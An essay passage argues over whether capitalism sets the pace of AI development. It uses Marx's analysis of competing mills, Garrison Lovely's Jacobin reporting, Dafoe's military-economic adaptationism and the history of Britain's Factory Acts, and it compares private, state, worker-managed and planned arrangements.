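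Marx reasoned about new technology in a similar way. Suppose every mill spends $10 to make a roll of cloth and sells it for $11. One mill buys a machine that lowers its cost to $7, cuts its price to $10 and earns $3 a roll while taking customers from the others. At that price the others earn nothing, so they must buy the machine or close. Once they all have it, the price falls to $8 and each mill earns $1 a roll again. The whole industry has changed its methods quickly, though no owner has made a lasting gain.

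### Lovely's application to AI

The journalist Garrison Lovely applied this kind of argument to AI companies in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity".

His argument doesn't depend on greedy founders. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations with a mission and came to rely on much larger companies for money. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and stock awards. A developer at one leading laboratory told Lovely that its leaders expected AI to make money unnecessary, so they sought profit mainly to raise funds. Their investors then pressed them for more profit. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubted "that intentions particularly matter" under such competition, which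 is very close to Marx's view of the mill owners.

Lovely also argued that employers gain directly from replacing labour, because an obedient AI that could do any job would never tire, join a union or ask for wages. In an online discussion of the article, he suggested that the leading laboratories are all corporations because a company can concentrate on profit, while a government also has to think about stability and popular support, which mass automation could threaten. He also thought governments were more likely to pay to reduce a risk to society, whereas companies tend to pass such risks on to others.

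The laboratories' corporate form is weak evidence that capitalism sets the pace of AI development. Corporations also make most of the world's cars and medicines, and in a capitalist economy one would expect them to lead any expensive industry, whether or not capitalism speeds up its development.

The argument about labour is better, but it shows only a difference in how strong the incentive to automate is. Suppose a company pays 1,000 people $60,000 each a year, and AI could do their work for $15 million a year. The company would save $45 million. Suppose also that 400 of those people can't find other work. If the government owned the company, it would have to pay each of them $30,000 in benefits and would lose $15,000 in tax on each of their wages. That would cost it $18 million, so it would still gain $27 million by automating. This is a weaker incentive than the private company's $45 million,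 and fear of losing the next election might weaken it further.

A developer with no rivals would still have a reason to build labour-saving AI, because it could charge employers for much of what they saved. Lovely's point about wages therefore helps explain why capitalists invest in AI more than why each developer wants to beat the others.

His article also contains evidence of other motives. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said creating digital superintelligence could be "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time". A scientist who believes that would want to be first under any economic system.

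### Would a socialist society hurry?

The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI. Lovely mentioned this in the online discussion but did not give Chalmers's reasons. He said his article described the world as it was, and that he had made few claims about a completely different system.

A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union developed nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism, and that in 1980 it spent a larger share of its income on research than the United States did. The reader added that it didn't handle these technologies more safely, citing the reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a military laboratory and killed at least 60 people.

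Another reply argued that capitalism should still be faster because AI progress requires huge numbers of chips, and under capitalism whoever owns the chips receives the income from them. A central planner could spend a fifth of national income on computers, but the officials would have less reason to do so because they would not personally collect the returns. A further reply accepted this but argued that the difference in speed was too small to make the economic system a very useful way to think about extinction risk.

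Nobody in the exchange estimated the difference in pace, but even a modest one could matter. If developers under capitalism would reach some dangerous capability in five years, developers working 20% more slowly under another system would take six years and three months. Amodei thinks roughly that much extra time could greatly reduce the risk if people use it to make AI safer.

The participants were also discussing different things. Chalmers was talking about pressure to develop AI, while the argument about ownership of chips is mostly about the ability to develop it quickly. An economy can have strong pressure but little ability, or the reverse.

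Suppose developers in a market economy would improve AI by 10 points a year without rivals and by 14 with them. Suppose also that developers in a planned economy, with fewer chips and more bureaucracy, would improve it by 2 points a year without a foreign military threat and by 6 with one. Rivalry adds four points in both economies, which triples the planned economy's speed but raises the market economy's by only 40%. The market economy is still more than twice as fast in a race. We could therefore learn very little about which economy was under more pressure by comparing their speeds. Soviet computing fits the planned economy in this example fairly well, since the country's leaders badly wanted to catch up but couldn't.

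### Dafoe's argument about competing societies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe published an argument that, if correct, limits how much any single country could gain by changing its economy. He was writing about technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices do. Many historians and sociologists reject this view because when they study an invention closely, they find people arguing over it and choosing among several designs.

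Dafoe proposed that both sides can be right at different scales. People have real choices about a particular machine in a particular decade, but over longer periods and larger areas, military and economic competition limits which choices survive, a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. A society that adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger can conquer its neighbours, attract their trade or lead them to copy it, while one that refuses tends to lose influence until it adopts the technology too. The technologies that spread are the ones that confer power, even if most people would have preferred to live without them.

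This is similar to Marx's argument, but with societies competing instead of mills. It implies that if one country replaced its AI companies with a cautious public laboratory, countries that did not do the same would overtake it.

Japan is a possible example of a country whose rulers could restrain a technology for as long as outsiders left them alone. In the seventeenth century, after a long civil war, they tightly controlled the making of guns and cut off most contact with foreigners. Japanese firearms changed little for about two centuries, though historians disagree about how far the country gave them up. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports, and within a generation it had built a modern army.

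But two centuries is a long time. Companies that fall behind can go bankrupt within a few years, whereas conquest has eliminated very few countries since 1945. A country with a weak economy usually survives with less influence. Competition between countries therefore affects technology slowly, unless leaders act early because they fear falling behind.

*No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, collects cases of premodern societies developing in surprisingly different directions. It concludes that more paths are workable than people tend to assume, though the number is not unlimited. It also considers the objection that these cases have little relevance to modern technology. The objection has some force, because ideas can now cross the world in a day, which leaves societies far less time to develop in isolation.

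*Engines of Power*, which Dafoe later wrote with Jeffrey Ding, examines technologies that, like AI, have uses throughout the economy. It argues that technologies such as electricity and the computer may have changed war more profoundly than individual weapons did. Ding and Dafoe expect the effects to be broad but delayed, and to favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. If so, a short lead in AI should matter little, as it did with electricity.

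Dafoe's argument therefore implies that most powerful countries would probably adopt AI eventually under almost any economic system. It is much less informative about the pace of development, because competition that works over decades would select much the same technologies whether the frontier rose by 14 points a year or by 7.

### Five other arrangements

"Another economic system" could mean many things, so the table compares today's arrangement with five alternatives. The answers are judgements based on the incentives in each arrangement, and nobody has built frontier AI under most of them.

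| Arrangement | Who gains by being first | Who bears the risk | Can one party refuse without being displaced? | Who supplies the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms in a market, as now | Shareholders, including many employees | The public, and investors up to what they put in | For weeks, as in 2026, but nobody has tried a year | Investors and lenders |
| State-owned firms in a market | Managers and the government that owns the firm | The public, who also pay for failures as taxpayers | The firm can if the state protects it, but its manager may lose the job | State budgets and state banks |
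| Worker-managed firms in a market | The firm's current workers | The public, and workers who could lose their jobs | Probably not for long, because customers can leave | Workers' forgone pay and lenders |
| One planner among rival states | Political leaders and the armed forces | Its own people and other countries | For years in most cases, unless weakness invites an attack | Taxpayers and consumers who go without |
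| A single worldwide planner | Officials and scientists who want credit | Everyone | The planner can, but a laboratory or citizen may be unable to refuse the planner | Taxpayers and consumers everywhere |
| Private firms under a common rule | The firm that first reaches the limit | The public, though the rule should lower the risk | Yes, if the rule binds every competitor | Investors and lenders |

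Public ownership alone does not remove the pressure to race. Suppose a government owns three AI companies, and one of them could take $1 billion of business from the other two by releasing a model early. The government would gain nothing overall, so it could order all three to slow down. But if it judges each manager by their own company's profits, the managers will race just as private owners would. The government can stop the companies from taking each other's business only by giving up some of the competition it wanted from having three companies.

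The result also depends on having a single owner. If three provinces each owned a company, each would want its own company to win. A central government could still overrule them, though it might hesitate if the winner paid more tax.

### When workers run the firm

Worker-managed firms sell in a market, but their workers choose the managers and share the profits. Such a firm might refuse to build something its members considered dangerous, but it would still need customers. In the nineteenth century, many workers had no more freedom to slow down than their employers. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, quotes a report in which men who worked overtime told a factory inspector that they would much prefer to work ten hours a day for less pay. They accepted longer hours because so many people were unemployed that others would immediately have taken their places if they had refused.

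Economic theory suggests that worker-managed firms would be slower mainly because they invest less. The economists Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich described the problem around 1970, with Yugoslavia in mind. If workers can't sell their share of the firm when they leave, they benefit from an investment only while they work there.

Suppose each worker could give up $10,000 of pay to buy equipment that raises the firm's income permanently, or put the money in a savings account at 5%. An outside owner would buy the equipment if it earned more than 5% a year, because the owner could later sell the firm for more. A worker who plans to leave in five years would not get the $10,000 back, so the equipment would have to earn about 23% a year to match the savings account. For a worker who plans to stay for 20 years, it would have to earn about 8%. A firm full of young researchers who often change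 jobs would therefore reject many projects that investors would fund.

Yugoslavia still invested heavily, largely because banks under political influence lent firms the money. AI developers would also have to borrow, because they need far more than their workers could save. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle alone costs about $6.6 million for each of Anthropic's employees. Lenders who supplied that much would want some control over how the firm used it, and they might press for speed as shareholders do.

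Workers who can sell their shares don't have to stay to benefit from an investment, but they have the same reason to hurry as other shareholders. OpenAI's board, which owed its duty to humanity and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The vast majority of employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Lovely notes that the dismissal had disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman also seems to have been popular, and later reporting suggested that the board had acted more out of distrust than an immediate concern about safety, so the employees weren't just supporting faster development. But they did overrule a board that OpenAI had designed to resist the influence of profit.

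Workers may also dislike being replaced. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes a man who gives Claude his team's hardest problems and gets impressive answers within minutes. He minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority. A worker-managed bank might reject software that made most of its members unnecessary, but a worker-managed AI developer would have less reason to hold back, because its members would earn money by replacing the bank's workers.

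### One planner or many

A planner who controlled one country's whole economy could end competition between its AI laboratories, but not competition with other countries, which was enough to make Soviet planners hurry. The strength of that pressure depends partly on whether the other countries can keep advancing on their own. Lovely cites a 2023 article in which Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two political scientists expected an American slowdown to slow China too. To the extent that Chinese developers still depend on copying American work, an American planner could be cautious without falling behind.

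A single worldwide planner would have no foreign rival. Scientists and departments might still compete for credit and budgets, as they do in universities, but the planner could reward them for something other than speed. The planner would also bear the consequences of a catastrophe, so it would have no reason to ignore the danger to others.

Such a planner might still choose to go fast. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing down AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 10 million such deaths. If the planner counts only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. A planner who expected the delay to make AI that much safer would wait, but one who thought AI was harmless, or that waiting wouldn't make it safer, would go at full speed.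 No other country would then be free to try a more careful approach.

A less drastic proposal would put only the inputs for AI under worldwide control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers to warn that AI could kill everyone, told Lovely that the world should put all AI hardware in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A treaty would bind companies, governments and armies equally. The rest of the economy could stay capitalist, because the plan requires only enough control over chips to stop anyone from racing.

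### The Factory Acts as a common rule

Marx's history includes an example of how a law can relieve the pressure of competition without abolishing markets. Before the passage about the "coercive force", he remarks that capital takes no account of workers' health "unless society forces it to do so". Britain's Factory Acts forced owners to shorten the working day, though it took several attempts.

The Ten Hours' Act took full effect in May 1848 and limited the working day of women and of people aged 13 to 18. Many owners evaded it with what Marx calls the relay system. The law let them spread each person's ten hours over a 15-hour period, and they moved workers in and out of the factory, or from one room to another, so that no inspector could tell how long anyone had worked. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported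 him in only one case.

Many of the magistrates owned mills. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed a relay scheme that the inspector refused to allow. A few months later, another spinner faced charges for using the same scheme. Eskrigge led the panel that acquitted the man, then introduced the scheme in his own factory. In February 1850 one of England's highest courts ruled that the earlier law on relays was unenforceable because of its wording.

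Some owners then began to complain, because magistrates applied different rules in different places and rural factories, which couldn't find enough workers to run relays, were at a disadvantage to factories in large towns. Marx remarked that capital's first demand is that all capitalists have an equal right to exploit labour. In August 1850 Parliament passed a compromise that raised the limit to ten and a half hours on weekdays, but required all work to be done between six in the morning and six in the evening, with the same mealtimes for everyone. Inspectors could now enforce the law by checking the time, and the relays ended.

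In 1863, 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, petitioned for a law restricting their own use of child labor because they didn't believe any agreement among manufacturers would hold. AI executives who ask Congress to limit the pace of development are in a similar position, and they also have to worry that an agreement among themselves could violate antitrust law.

The history offers two lessons for AI. The first is that a slightly weaker rule that inspectors can check may restrain companies more than a stricter one they can't. Training happens inside private data centres, so a required wait before a company uses a new model would be harder to check than factory hours, unless inspectors could see the company's internal records. The second is that enforcement has to be independent. Under the White House Accord, the companies largely supervise themselves, as Lancashire's mill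 owners did when they sat as magistrates.

Mill owners had warned that only relays could preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under the Ten Hours' Act. The warning was at least exaggerated, since Britain was still the world's leading manufacturer two decades after Parliament ended relays. But a shorter working day reduced the mills' output only in part, and owners could make up some of the loss with better machines. A limit on AI development would hold back improvement of the technology itself. If the limit bound only American developers, foreign developers could keep improving their systems, whether private investors, workers or the state owned the American laboratories.
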